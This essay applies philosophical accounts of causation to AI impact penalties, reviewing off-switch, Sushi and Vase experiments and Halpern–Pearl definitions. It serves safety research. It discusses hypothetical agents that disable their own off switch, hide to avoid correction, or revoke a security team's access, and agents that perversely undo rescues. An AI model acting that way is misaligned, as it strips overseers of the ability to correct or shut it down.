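The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which Pam throws a brick through the wall of an aquarium before Bob can do the same, and the water soaks the carpet. Her throw seems to have caused the soaking, but it satisfies neither of Hall's two concepts of causation, dependence and production. The soaking does not depend on her throw, because Bob would have broken the glass anyway, and her throw did not produce it, because she only removed the glass that was holding the water back.

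| The check at 10:00 | Did the agent produce the loss? | Does the loss depend on the agent? | And if we hold the actual facts about the check and the second agent fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | No | Yes | Yes |
| Already broken | No | No | No |
| Working, but a second agent is about to disable it | No | No | Yes |

The last column holds fixed a fact about what actually happened, as Halpern did with Billy's rock. If we hold fixed that the second agent never touched the check, the archive survives without the first agent's command. In the middle row, the fact held fixed is that the check was broken, and the archive is still lost without the command. Adding a penalty for production to a penalty for dependence would therefore still give a total of zero in the third row.

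### Triggers, catapults and drowning

Schaffer objects that one could defend production by denying that disabling a safeguard causes the harm, but only by excluding far too much. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Pam launches her brick with a catapult. Her lever only releases a catch, and the energy that moves the brick was already in the catapult. It would be strange if she caused the window to break by throwing the brick but not by using the catapult. Many guns work the same way, because the trigger withdraws a catch that holds back a spring. A gene that switches on when a molecule disables its repressor is another example, which Kistler counts among the striking cases.

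Some philosophers accept that removing an obstacle doesn't cause what follows. Jerrold Aronson, who analysed causation as the transfer of a quantity, said that releasing the catch on a stretched spring doesn't cause the attached weight to accelerate, because the release transfers nothing to the weight.

Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, offers a more conciliatory answer. He holds that a genuine cause is linked to its effect by physical processes that carry a conserved quantity such as momentum. Preventions and omissions lack that link, and he calls them quasi-causation. An event *A* prevents *B* if *A* occurs, *B* doesn't, and some other event *x* meets two conditions:

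- *A* interacted with a process that *x* had started.
- If *A* had not occurred, *x* would have caused *B*.

An omission quasi-causes *B* if some *x* caused *B* and the omitted act would have prevented *B* by interacting with *x*. Both definitions take "caused" as given, so they work with any theory of causation. When the agent disables the check, one prevention blocks another, and Dowe treats such cases as more complex cases of the same kind.

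Dowe then has to explain why people so readily call these cases causation. Part of his explanation is that causation and quasi-causation are often hard to tell apart. Holding someone's head under water seems clearly to cause her death, but it works by preventing her from getting oxygen, so it is quasi-causation. Smoking may cause heart disease in a similar way, by stopping processes that would otherwise have kept diseased cells in check. Dowe says the distinction matters only in metaphysics. He grants that quasi-causes also raise the chances of their effects, help to explain them, and can serve as means to an end. Arguably they track moral responsibility just as causes do.

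According to the introduction to Dowe's chapter, Schaffer thinks negative causation gives us everything we could want from causation, so there is no reason to draw a line between the two. Dowe replies that our intuitions can't settle where the line goes. People accept that the drowner caused a death, but not that someone caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and stop a shark, though most theories have to treat the two cases alike. Fazekas and Kampis, in *Turning Negative Causation Back to Positive*, also defend the physical view of causation, arguing that philosophers gave it up too quickly because of negative causation.

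For an impact penalty, Dowe's concession that quasi-causation can be treated like causation in practice matters more than the disagreement over whether it is real causation. Even if a robot that holds someone underwater only quasi-causes the drowning, its designer would want the penalty to cover the death as well as the holding.

The difficulty arises even in the simplest archive case, where the agent itself deletes the files. On many file systems, a delete command removes the file's entry and marks its space as free, and other programs later overwrite the contents. Described that way, the agent removed the entry that was stopping other programs from destroying the archive, which is double prevention. A designer who relied on production would have to choose a level of description at which deleting a file counts as destroying it.

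### The off-switch experiment

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether their penalties would stop an agent from disabling its own off switch. They took the test from Turner and colleagues. In it, the switch ends the episode before the agent can reach its goal, unless the agent disables it. The results depended on the baseline and on whether the measure counted gains.

| Deviation measure | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline |
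|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, counting only decreases | Left the switch alone | Disabled the switch |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, counting all differences | Left the switch alone | Left the switch alone |

The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a state where the agent is off and can do almost nothing. An agent that has disabled the switch can do more, so a measure that counts only decreases in reachability leaves out nearly all of the difference. Suppose the world has 20 states, one of which is being switched off. From that state, the agent can reach only the state itself. After disabling the switch, it can reach 15 of the others but not the switched-off state. With undiscounted relative reachability, the penalty is 1/20 (0.05) if only decreases count and 16/20 (0.8)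 if all differences count.

Unreachability presumably worked because it measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, and an agent without a working off switch can't get back to being off. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the agents with the starting-state baseline left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible.

The but-for comparison with the inaction baseline therefore worked. It showed that the agent kept running only because it had disabled the switch, but the measure did not count this difference. Tuning the weight didn't help, since the measures that counted only decreases failed even at the best weight the researchers tried.

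The experiment didn't include the stepwise inaction baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues recommend elsewhere in the paper, because their rollouts need a deterministic world and this test doesn't have one. They refer readers to Turner and colleagues, whose agent failed the test when it compared only a single step. The pattern also didn't hold in a similar test where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode, so the pattern depends partly on how the designer models a shutdown.

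The experiment also did not test safeguards that protect someone else. Disabling the storage company's permission check leads to the loss of the archive, which is a decrease, so a measure that counts only decreases could register it when used with rollouts. Off switches are unusual because disabling one mainly benefits the agent. A designer can cover both kinds of safeguard by counting all differences, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that this can also make it harder for the agent to bring about desirable changes.

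### Doing nothing while harm happens

The agent with the permission check acted, but an agent can also do nothing while a harm occurs that it could have stopped. With a stepwise baseline, an agent that takes the noop receives no penalty under any measure, by definition, and raising *β* doesn't change that. The same is true with a baseline of inaction from the start if the agent has done nothing since the start.

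Designers often want an impact measure that does not penalize an agent for every harm it fails to prevent. Hall points out that if dependence were enough for causation by omission, the causes of his typing would include the failure of a meteorite to hit his house and the failure of the President to walk in and interrupt him. A penalty for every harm an agent could have prevented would cover most of the misfortunes it could affect, and would push it to interfere everywhere.

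A designer does not want an impact penalty to ignore omissions by an agent whose job is to keep watch. If watching is the whole job, the task reward can cover these omissions, because an agent assigned to watch backups fails at its task if it neglects them. But an omission can go unpenalized when the duty falls outside the stated reward. Suppose a company puts every software change into service unless a reviewing agent objects within an hour, and the agent's reward counts only the faults it reports. The agent can then let a dangerous change through without penalty by staying silent.

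Taking on a duty can also disable a safeguard. Suppose an agent offers to watch a disk, so the colleague who had been watching it goes home. The disk will fail in 60 minutes, destroying an archive worth 100 unless somebody copies the files first. The table uses a discount factor of 0.999 and counts only losses.

| Comparison | Agent takes over and copies the files | Agent takes over and does nothing |
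|---|---|---|
| Last action with a noop, with rollouts | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Everything since the start with inaction | 0 | 100 at every step after the loss |

Rollouts penalize the agent when it takes over, because the simulation assumes that it will do nothing from then on. After that, neglect adds no further penalty, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to keep its promise. The comparison with inaction from the start works better, because in that baseline the colleague stays and saves the archive. If nobody had been watching the disk before, neither comparison would penalize the agent for neglect.

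An agent can also let a safeguard lapse instead of disabling it. If the company's alarm works only while the agent renews the alarm's licence each month, an agent that wants the alarm off can skip the renewal. Rollouts would penalize the agent for switching the alarm off, but not for skipping the renewal.

### Omissions that breach a norm

Some philosophers would count only certain omissions as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sarah McGrath with suggesting that our intuitions about which absences are causes may depend on what we expect as normal. On a stronger version of this view, an omission is a cause only if it breaches a norm. That would explain why people blame the gardener, not the Queen, for the dead plants. It would also mean that the absence of a meteorite in Hall's example is not a cause, since nobody expects one.

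The view gives sensible results for agents that keep watch. The agent that promised to watch the disk breached a norm, and an agent working on an unrelated spreadsheet did not. The view can also take account of what the agent knew. Dowe contrasts someone who fails to report information about a terrorist attack with someone who fails to visit the pub where he would have overheard the plot. His theory treats the two alike, but he allows that knowledge and negligence explain why people judge them differently. Similarly, an agent that read a warning about the disk and ignored it can be criticized in a way that an agent with no reason to open the log containing it can't.

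Schaffer's account of omissions suggests how to build this into a penalty. When we say the flowers wilted because the gardener failed to water them, he takes us to mean that they wilted because the gardener did something else, such as watching television, rather than watering them. A noop baseline can't capture this contrast for an idle agent, because it compares doing nothing with doing nothing. A designer could instead use the expected action as the baseline. In the disk example, that action is copying the files before the disk fails, so an idle agent would be penalized for the loss of the whole archive.

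Adding the agent's duties to the baseline is like replacing the noop with following the road for the agent on the winding road. It has the same drawback, which is that the baseline now depends on the task. The designer has to write down the agent's duties in advance. An impact penalty was supposed to make up for what she forgot to write down, but it can't do that for a duty she also left out of the baseline.

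Philosophers also object that causation is no longer objective if it depends on what people regard as normal. Christopher Hitchcock replies that judgments about particular causes can depend on pragmatic criteria while the underlying causal structure stays objective. That reply is good enough for an impact penalty, because the equations for the disk are the same whoever was supposed to be watching it, and the designer can decide which departures from them to penalize.

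She also has to decide what "normal" means. If staff ignore nine out of ten disk warnings they receive, ignoring a warning is normal in the sense of usual, even though their job requires them to respond. A baseline learned from records of their behavior would let the agent ignore warnings too.

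## Whether preventing an outcome counts as impact

An agent that copies a customer's files before the disk fails prevents a loss. It causes no new event in the customer's life, since the files go on existing, but the outcome is still very different from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Designers have to decide whether to penalize the agent for that difference.

Suppose the company scheduled the 10:05 deletion because customers had asked it to erase their data. An agent that cancels the job leaves every file where it was. The case for counting this as impact is that the agent overrules the company, breaks a promise to the customers, and takes options away from other people, such as staff who were counting on the freed disk space.

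The argument against counting prevention as impact is that some tasks consist of prevention, such as removing a computer virus before it spreads. In *Worrying about the Vase*, the post that introduced whitelisting, Turner quotes Krakovna's complaint that one early measure penalizes breaking a vase as heavily as saving it, "though the first action is clearly worse". The extreme case is Armstrong's AI that would not help to stop an asteroid.

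Turner and colleagues observe that every baseline rests on an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. A starting-state baseline rests on the assumption that people have already arranged things as they want them, and an inaction baseline on the assumption that they have started processes that will do so, as the owner of a sushi restaurant does with a conveyor belt. Under the second assumption, preventing what a process was about to do is suspect, unless the agent has to correct that process.

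### One belt, two objects

Krakovna and colleagues built two small simulated worlds to separate these situations. A Future of Life Institute article describes an early version as a single world with two variants. In both, a conveyor belt carries an object to its end, where something irreversible happens to the object. In one variant the object is a vase, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. In the other it is a sushi dish, and the agent earns nothing for touching it. An agent with no penalty would behave correctly in both, so any misbehavior comes from the penalty.

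In the Sushi world that Krakovna and colleagues used for their main comparison, the belt moves one square after every action, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and removing the dish on the way takes no extra steps. In the Vase world, the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

These agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate value for every state and action instead of using a neural network. Each trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 is the best possible behavior and 0 is the unwanted behavior. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8 in Sushi and 0.98 in Vase.

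They then combined each of three baselines with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. They varied whether the measures discounted states that take longer to reach, and whether relative reachability and attainable utility counted only losses or all differences. Failures occurred only with the starting-state baseline in Sushi and the inaction baseline in Vase.

| Deviation measure | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline |
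|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Left the dish alone | Put the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Left the dish alone | Kept the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted | Took the dish | Put the vase back |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | Took the dish | Kept the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all differences | Took the dish | Put the vase back |
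| Attainable utility, losses only | Took the dish | Put the vase back in some runs |
| Attainable utility, all differences | Took the dish | Put the vase back |

With the starting-state baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 in Sushi. The diner eating the dish changes the starting state, so the agent lowers its penalty by preventing it. Because the two routes to the goal are equally long, any positive weight on the penalty makes the agent take the dish, so tuning the weight could not help. Unreachability passed only because the agent can't get back to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 and gives the agent no reason to prefer either route.

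Under the inaction baseline, preventing an outcome counts as impact for as long as the rescued object survives. In Vase, the baseline soon contains a broken vase, so an intact one counts as a deviation at every step. Suppose the agent rescues the vase at step 3 and receives a penalty of 0.5 a step from then on. If it leaves the vase safe, the penalty adds up to 8.5 over the remaining 17 steps. If it puts the vase back on the belt, it avoids most of that penalty and keeps the reward of 50 it has already earned. Here too, any positive penalty weight produces the bad behavior. Discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both scored 0.

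Undiscounted relative reachability avoided this when it counted only losses. The agent can always put a rescued vase back, so the rescue makes no state unreachable and incurs no penalty. With discounting, the rescue does incur a penalty, because states with the vase on the belt now take a few more steps to reach. Krakovna and colleagues attributed the mixed result for attainable utility to learning that had probably not converged.

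With the stepwise baseline, every measure passed both tests. A measure that counts all differences penalizes the rescue once, when it happens, and the reward of 50 outweighs the penalty.

Passing Sushi shows only that the penalty gives the agent no reason to take the dish, not that taking it would be penalized. If the agent could put the dish back, as it can the vase, the undiscounted measure of losses would not penalize removing it, and an agent with some small reason of its own to move the dish would do so. The belt behaves identically in the two worlds, so a measure that doesn't penalize saving the vase tends not to penalize taking the sushi.

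### Repeating the tests

Turner and colleagues ran their own versions, with agents that planned nine steps ahead using a perfect model of the world. In their interference test, the agent with a starting-state baseline blocked a pallet that was moving towards a person. A DeepMind blog post, *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, reports that the two sets of experiments gave similar results, except for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch test.

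In their later paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues gave interference a formal definition. They remove the task reward, so that the agent earns only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects. An incentive to interfere exists if some policy π then earns more in total than the baseline policy π′:

*W*(π) > *W*(π′)

Their simplest example has two states, which we can read as food uneaten (state 0) and food eaten (state 1). The baseline policy lets the person eat, and nobody can undo that. Let *F₀* and *F₁* be the probabilities that a future task will need each state. From the second step on, the two policies earn

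- *γβF₁* if the agent lets the person eat
- *γβ*(*F₀* + *γF₁*) if it keeps the food away, since it can still allow the meal later

The agent benefits from keeping the food away whenever *F₀* > (1 − *γ*)*F₁*. With a discount factor of 0.99, it therefore takes the food unless tasks that need it eaten are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need it uneaten. The reference agent described earlier removes this incentive, because it can't reach the uneaten food either.

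The paper also tests a harder version of Sushi, in which taking the dish makes the route to the goal longer. Over ten seeds, an agent without the reference agent made the detour and took the dish in every episode, and an agent with it never did. The paper then replaces the exact calculation with a small neural network that estimates how well the agent can reach various goals. Over 50 seeds, the agent interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without the reference agent and 0.05 times with it.

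The network also ran on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, where the exact method ran out of memory. The network left about one box per episode stuck in a bad position, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward. This test is larger than the tabular ones, but it still uses a grid and came from the same research group.

The diner in Sushi always eats, but real people are less predictable. In another example from the paper, a person walks into a room where the agent is standing idle and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not restrain the person, and it should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time. Suppose a future task needs the vase and there is no discounting. If chance plays out separately for the real agent and the reference agent, an idle agent can do the task only when the vase survives for both, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 =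 0.81. Blocking the person raises this to 0.9, so the agent has a reason to interfere.

If both worlds have the same random events, the probability is 0.9 either way and the incentive disappears. Krakovna and colleagues propose defining interference this way, by fixing the random numbers that drive the simulation. They don't know how to do this outside a simulation, where nobody can look up what the person would have done.

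### Cleaning up

Putting the vase back on the belt is a perverse way for an agent to undo its own effect, but in other cases people want the effect undone. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives the example of an agent driving along a straight road towards a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. Once the agent has accelerated, doing nothing keeps the car moving at the same speed.

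Suppose a dead pedestrian counts as a deviation of 100, with no discounting. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent receives a penalty of 100 for accelerating, because the car hits the pedestrian in the simulated future. After that, the collision is the default, so driving through the light adds no penalty. If the measure counts all differences, braking adds another penalty of 100 because it prevents the collision. With a baseline of inaction from the start, the car never leaves home and the pedestrian lives, so the agent avoids the penalty by stopping.

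But using inaction from the start as the baseline also makes the agent return the vase to the belt. If a measure penalizes delayed effects until the agent undoes them, it will usually give the agent an incentive to undo wanted effects too. If it penalizes each action only once, the agent has no incentive to clean up afterward. The starting-state baseline avoids this trade-off, but it again gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

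Braking and returning the vase differ in whether the effect is part of the task, and the baseline doesn't capture that difference. Krakovna therefore builds it into the task reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step while the vase is safe, instead of once for removing it. If the reward is 1 per step and the penalty is 0.5, the agent gains by leaving the vase where it is. If the penalty were 2, the agent would lose by leaving it there, but it would have had no reason to rescue the vase in the first place. The designer has to describe what the agent should achieve, which is easier than listing everything it should avoid.

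If such a reward isn't practical, she suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. After rescuing the vase, the agent then compares the world with one where the vase is already off the belt. The designer still needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch effects that haven't happened yet.

Both proposals leave open how long the agent should go on cleaning up. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) want a robot to close a door it opened to fetch groceries. But they warn that reversing changes made long ago could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on them. Suppose an agent merged two customer databases a year ago, and the billing department now runs on the merged one. An agent still trying to restore the state that inaction would have produced would split the database. Naiff and Goel suggest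 comparing whole plans with inaction over a limited window, which allows some cleaning up but misses any effect after the window closes.

### The replies

Rohin Shah (not the Shah who built the replay tool) replied to Krakovna's post with a summary that a contributor called Flo wrote for the Alignment Newsletter. Flo agreed that offsetting is not always bad and liked the idea of handling the bad cases through the task reward. Shah himself had raised a more basic doubt, arguing that no useful measure of impact can ignore what people value. Krakovna conceded this point on AXRP.

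Armstrong made a similar objection. A pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad, while a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine, so he thinks the agent needs to know what the changes mean. Krakovna replied that her example concerned only the baseline, which should encourage the agent to undo any delayed effect. She uses the deviation measure to compare the size of the effects, since killing a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. That works less well for prevention, because an agent that stops a diner from eating may remove none of its own options if the dish is still there for it to use.

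Turner distinguishes between stopping an agent from seeking catastrophic power and preventing ordinary side effects. He concentrates on the first because he thinks that, with a superhuman agent, the second is hopeless until the first is solved. He expects that a clean solution to the first wouldn't require the agent to know what changes mean to people, and that designers can make a lot of progress on the second without that knowledge too. But he concedes that fully solving the second would require it, because the penalty doesn't reflect how much people care about cats compared with pigeons. It also doesn't count a vase broken on the other side of the planet, because the break doesn't affect what the agent can achieve.

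Another commenter, adamShimi, asked whether the measure should also judge the baseline, since the default outcome is sometimes what ought to happen and sometimes a death. Krakovna answered that the baseline describes what happens by default, and that specifying what ought to happen usually requires human input for each new environment. adamShimi then suggested comparing the agent's options with the current state. Turner objected that in the current state the agent is running and able to avoid shutdown, so it would be penalized heavily for letting people switch it off. This would give the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

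### If preventing is not causing

A test for production seems to avoid counting prevention as impact. On Hall's definition, an event can't produce an absence, so an agent that prevents an event has not produced its absence. A designer could penalize the agent when a harmful event occurs, and only if the agent produced it.

In Sushi, the diner produces the eating, so the agent incurs no penalty and has no reason to step in. In Vase, rescuing the vase produces only a change of position, while putting it back starts the sequence that ends in the breakage. The agent therefore rescues the vase and doesn't put it back. The test also gives the right result at the red light, because accelerating would produce the collision and braking avoids it. It fails when the agent leaves the front door open on its way to the store and the wind knocks over the vase. This is a case of double prevention, because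 opening the door only removed what was keeping the wind out.

| Case | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase, with a single reward | Puts it back | Keeps it safe | Keeps it safe |
| Red light | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Open door and wind | Closes the door | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |

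The table is based on the assumption that the agent has no reason to prevent anything beyond its task. But an agent that wants the square where the dish is standing can take the dish, and a test for production would count the moved plate as impact but not the diner's missed meal. If the pallet in Turner and colleagues' test were carrying medicine to the person, the production test would not penalize the agent for blocking it either. When the agent cancels the customers' deletion request, the production test counts only one changed entry in a schedule, not the deletion that the agent prevented.

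*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes an approach with a similar gap. The approach trains agents so that they have no incentive to control some delicate part of the world. The paper distinguishes this from training them to avoid influencing that part or to keep it constant. Such an agent would have no reason to take the sushi to affect the diner, but it could still knock the dish off the belt while doing something else.

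The difference between counterfactual dependence and causal production matters most for an agent that resists control. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that avoids correction by hiding in the factory. It prevents its own shutdown, but all it produces is a change in its own position. An agent in an office could cancel an audit, hold a file lock that keeps a colleague out, or revoke the security team's access, and each of these works by stopping other people from acting. The designer could penalize the small events themselves, such as revoking an account. But revoking the security team's access appears in the log as the same kind of event as closing a former employee's account, and the two differ mainly in what they prevent.

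## Definitions of actual cause in structural equations

A test for production misses most of what an agent prevents, and the but-for test misses effects that a backup would have produced if the agent hadn't. Since 2001, computer scientists and philosophers have looked for a single definition that has neither flaw and that a program can compute from structural equations. The relation they want to define, called actual causation, holds when one particular event causes another. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a different kind of claim because it is about smoking in general.

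Halpern and Judea Pearl, also a computer scientist, published the most influential definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 modification is the simplest of the three versions.

### Three conditions

Let *X* stand for one variable or several, and let *x* be the value it actually had. In a given model and situation, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

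- AC1: *X* = *x* and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There is another value *x′*, and a set *W* of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if *X* had been *x′* and every variable in *W* had kept its actual value.
- AC3: No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions by itself.

AC3 requires that a cause include no unnecessary events. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. AC2 is the but-for test with the option of holding a set of variables, *W*, at their actual values. If *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any individual event that passes that test still counts as a cause.

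We can apply this to the late version of the archive case, with *C* for the agent's command, *E* for the resulting erasure, *J* for an erasure by the job and *G* for the loss at noon, as before. Let *S* be 1 if the job is on the schedule. Then

*E* = *C*

*J* = min(*S*, 1 − *E*)

*G* = max(*E*, *J*)

| Test | *C* | *S* | *E* | *J* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
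| Set *C* to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set *C* to 0, freeze *J* at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set *S* to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The archive survives in the third test, so the command is a cause. No similar test makes the schedule a cause, because *E* was actually 1 and freezing it at that value guarantees the loss. The early version, in which the command cancels the job, gives the same result, whereas Lewis's chain of dependence gave different results for the two versions.

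Beckers and Vennekens object that the situation in the third test contradicts the story, because the files are intact and a working job is scheduled, yet the job erases nothing. Halpern and Pass defend the freezing as a way of following one causal path. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's opinion of the applicant's reliability. Freezing that opinion isolates the effect through salary. Freezing *J* likewise isolates the command's effect through its own erasure of the files. The situation in the third test is artificial, but it doesn't have to be a forecast of what would have happened.

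### A cause made of 41 reports

On the night when all 100 agents ran reports, no single report meets AC2, because holding the other 99 at their actual values keeps them running and the server still fails. The server would still have failed if 40 reports had not run, since 60 would have remained, but it would have survived with 41 fewer. AC3 excludes any larger set. Every set of 41 reports is therefore a cause, and there are about 2 × 10²⁸ such sets. A single report is only what Halpern calls part of a cause.

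A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to trace a system's failure to its components through AND and OR gates. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, prove that in every fault tree, a set of component failures is a cause exactly when the system would have worked without those failures and no smaller set within it has that property.

Halpern sees this result as arguably an advantage, because it distinguishes this night from one with exactly 60 reports, when each report is a cause by itself. But an event's status as only "part" of a cause can change when variables are added to the model. In the example of a forest fire that either lightning or a match could have started, he adds variables for whether the fire started through the lightning alone, the match alone or both. Holding the first two fixed at 0 makes the lightning a cause by itself,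 and likewise the match.

Under both earlier versions, each of the 100 reports is a full cause without any extra variables, because the tester may give the variables in *W* values they never had. If we imagine that 40 other agents ran nothing, the outcome depends on each remaining report. The 2001 version limits this freedom by requiring that restoring *X* = *x* bring the outcome back under the imagined values, even if the tester also returns other variables on the causal path to their actual values.

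That was not enough to handle an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't shoot. A third man loads his own gun and shoots a prisoner dead. If we imagine that the second man shot and the third didn't, the death depends on the first man's loading, so the 2001 version counts the loading as a cause. The 2005 version also requires that, with the candidate cause in place, the outcome still occurs when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we remove just the third man's shot, the prisoner lives even though the first man loaded the gun, so the loading is no longer a cause.

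The 2005 version still gives strange results for elections. If candidate A beats B by 17 votes to 2, it does not count B's voters as causes of A's victory. But adding a candidate C who receives no votes makes B's voters causes. If eight of A's voters had chosen C, the count would have been 9–2–8, and one of B's voters could then have forced a tie by switching to C. The modified version excludes this scenario because nobody actually voted for C. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a full cause under both earlier ones, and the election shows that the reverse does not hold.

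### Different cases with the same equations

Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. Let *N* be 1 if there is no poison, *B* be 1 if there is an antidote and *V* be 1 if the victim survives. Then *V* = max(*N*, *B*), and both *N* and *B* are 1. The same equation describes the fire that either lightning or a match could start. Most people would say that the match helped to cause the fire but the antidote did not save the victim. But a definition that uses only the equations must treat the match and the antidote alike. The two earlier Halpern–Pearl versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, and the modified version counts it as part of a cause.

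The early archive case also has a twin. Suppose the company has ordered a deletion, which runs on its second server unless the agent picks the first. Let *F* be 1 if the agent picks the first server, and let *E₁* and *E₂* show which server erased the files. Then

*E₁* = *F*

*E₂* = 1 − *F*

*G* = max(*E₁*, *E₂*)

These equations describe an agent that deletes an archive without permission and thereby cancels the job, if the job is certain to be on the schedule. Under the modified definition, the choice of server causes the loss, because freezing *E₂* at 0 and setting *F* to 0 saves the archive. Halpern gets the same result for the engineer who switches a train between two tracks that rejoin, if the model has a variable for the train's presence on each track.

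To tell such cases apart, a definition needs information that the equations leave out. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) adds a theory of what is normal. In a later version that Halpern developed with Hitchcock, the test for causation may not rely on a situation less normal than the actual one. It is abnormal for a train to stay off the left track when the switch points there, so the engineer no longer counts as a cause of its arrival. However, someone has to rank situations by normality, and for a company's storage system that would be the designer.

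Beckers and Vennekens use timing to make production precise. A fact directly produces an outcome if it is a necessary member of a set of actual facts that was sufficient for the outcome and complete by the time the outcome occurred. Their definition of actual cause requires that the fact produced the outcome and that its absence would not have produced the same outcome. They prove that an outcome depends on a fact exactly when the fact produces the outcome and its absence would have produced the outcome's absence, so their definition keeps the first condition and weakens the second.

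This definition handles the choice of server well. Not picking the first server would also have produced the loss, so the choice is not a cause. The antidote is a harder case. If the assassin gave up before the bodyguard acted, the coffee was already safe and the antidote is not a cause of survival. If the antidote went in first, it is a cause, even if the victim never drinks the coffee. Beckers and Vennekens admit that this sounds wrong at first. They attribute this to vagueness about when an omission happens, and prefer to correct the intuition rather than the definition.

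The philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther rely on norms instead. In their 2025 definition, the tester leaves open whether the candidate cause and the outcome occurred, and keeps as many other actual facts as possible without settling either question. The candidate is a cause if supposing that it occurred then guarantees the outcome. Any fact the tester drops must be more "deviant" than its opposite, unless it lies upstream or downstream of the candidate. An event normally counts as more deviant than an absence.

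This works well for the fire and the antidote. To test the match, the tester drops the lightning, which is an event, and the match then guarantees the fire. To test the antidote, the tester would have to drop the absence of poison, which is not deviant, so the antidote isn't a cause. None of the three Halpern–Pearl versions separates these cases without also considering normality.

The definition does worse when there is a backup. Beckers (2026) compares two stories in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*. In the first, a trainee assassin kills a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The supervisor's readiness breaches a moral norm, so the tester may drop it, and by the definition the trainee caused the death. In the second, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. The norm requires that readiness, so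 the tester must keep it, and by the definition the trainee did not cause the survival. Similarly, the agent's unauthorised command would not be a cause of the loss if the 10:05 job carried out a legal duty to erase the archive, but it would be a cause if someone had scheduled the job in breach of the rules.

Beckers also attacks the theory behind the definition. Andreas and Günther have proposed seven definitions in seven papers and sorted them into rival types, and they present the latest as an alternative to counterfactual accounts. Beckers proves that it is equivalent both to one of their earlier definitions, supposedly of a different type, and to a version based on what would have followed without the cause. He adds that they once separated the trainee assassin from the engineer by the structure of the equations and now do so by deviance, but cite the intuitive verdicts as evidence both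 times. Beckers has a rival definition to defend, but the surgeon case doesn't depend on it. A designer can't ignore that case but can ignore the equivalence proofs, since equivalent definitions would produce the same penalties.

### Which facts may stay fixed

Under Halpern and Pass's general definition, a cause passes the but-for test while some true statement *τ* stays fixed. This definition does not need structural equations and works with any theory of what would have happened, including Lewis's, which is based on the possible situations closest to the actual one. If *τ* may only combine plain facts about variables, such as "the job erased nothing", the general definition agrees with the modified definition in every structural model.

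With Lewis's theory, the older and new definitions can give different answers, and the new one's is sometimes better. Suppose Bob is in a room with a bomb that he can disarm by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away and the bomb explodes. In the older definition, AC2 requires only that some alternative would have prevented the explosion. Entering the right code would have, so his running away is a cause. In the new definition, with *τ* limited to plain facts, it matters which code he would have entered if he had stayed. Running away is a cause if he knew the code but not if he didn't. If the code has only one digit, though, Halpern and Pass think the older answer is arguably right.

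The definition counts too many things as causes if *τ* may contain "or". In the archive case, it is true that either the agent's command or the job failed to erase the files. If the job had not been on the schedule, this statement could still have been true because neither erased anything, and then the archive would have survived. Halpern and Pass read "if" in structural models so that one such possibility is enough, which makes the schedule a cause of a loss to which it contributed nothing. They note that if *τ* can be any statement containing "or", everything that happened becomes a cause of the outcome.

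### The verdicts side by side

The five candidate causes tested in the table are the agent's command in the early archive case, its command in the late archive case, one of the 100 reports, the agent's disabling of the permission check, and the antidote.

| Definition | Early preemption | Late preemption | Overdetermination | Double prevention | Unreal threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No | Yes | No |
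| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified | Yes | Yes | Part of a cause | Yes | Part of a cause |
| Beckers and Vennekens | Only if the job might have failed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the assassin gave up first |
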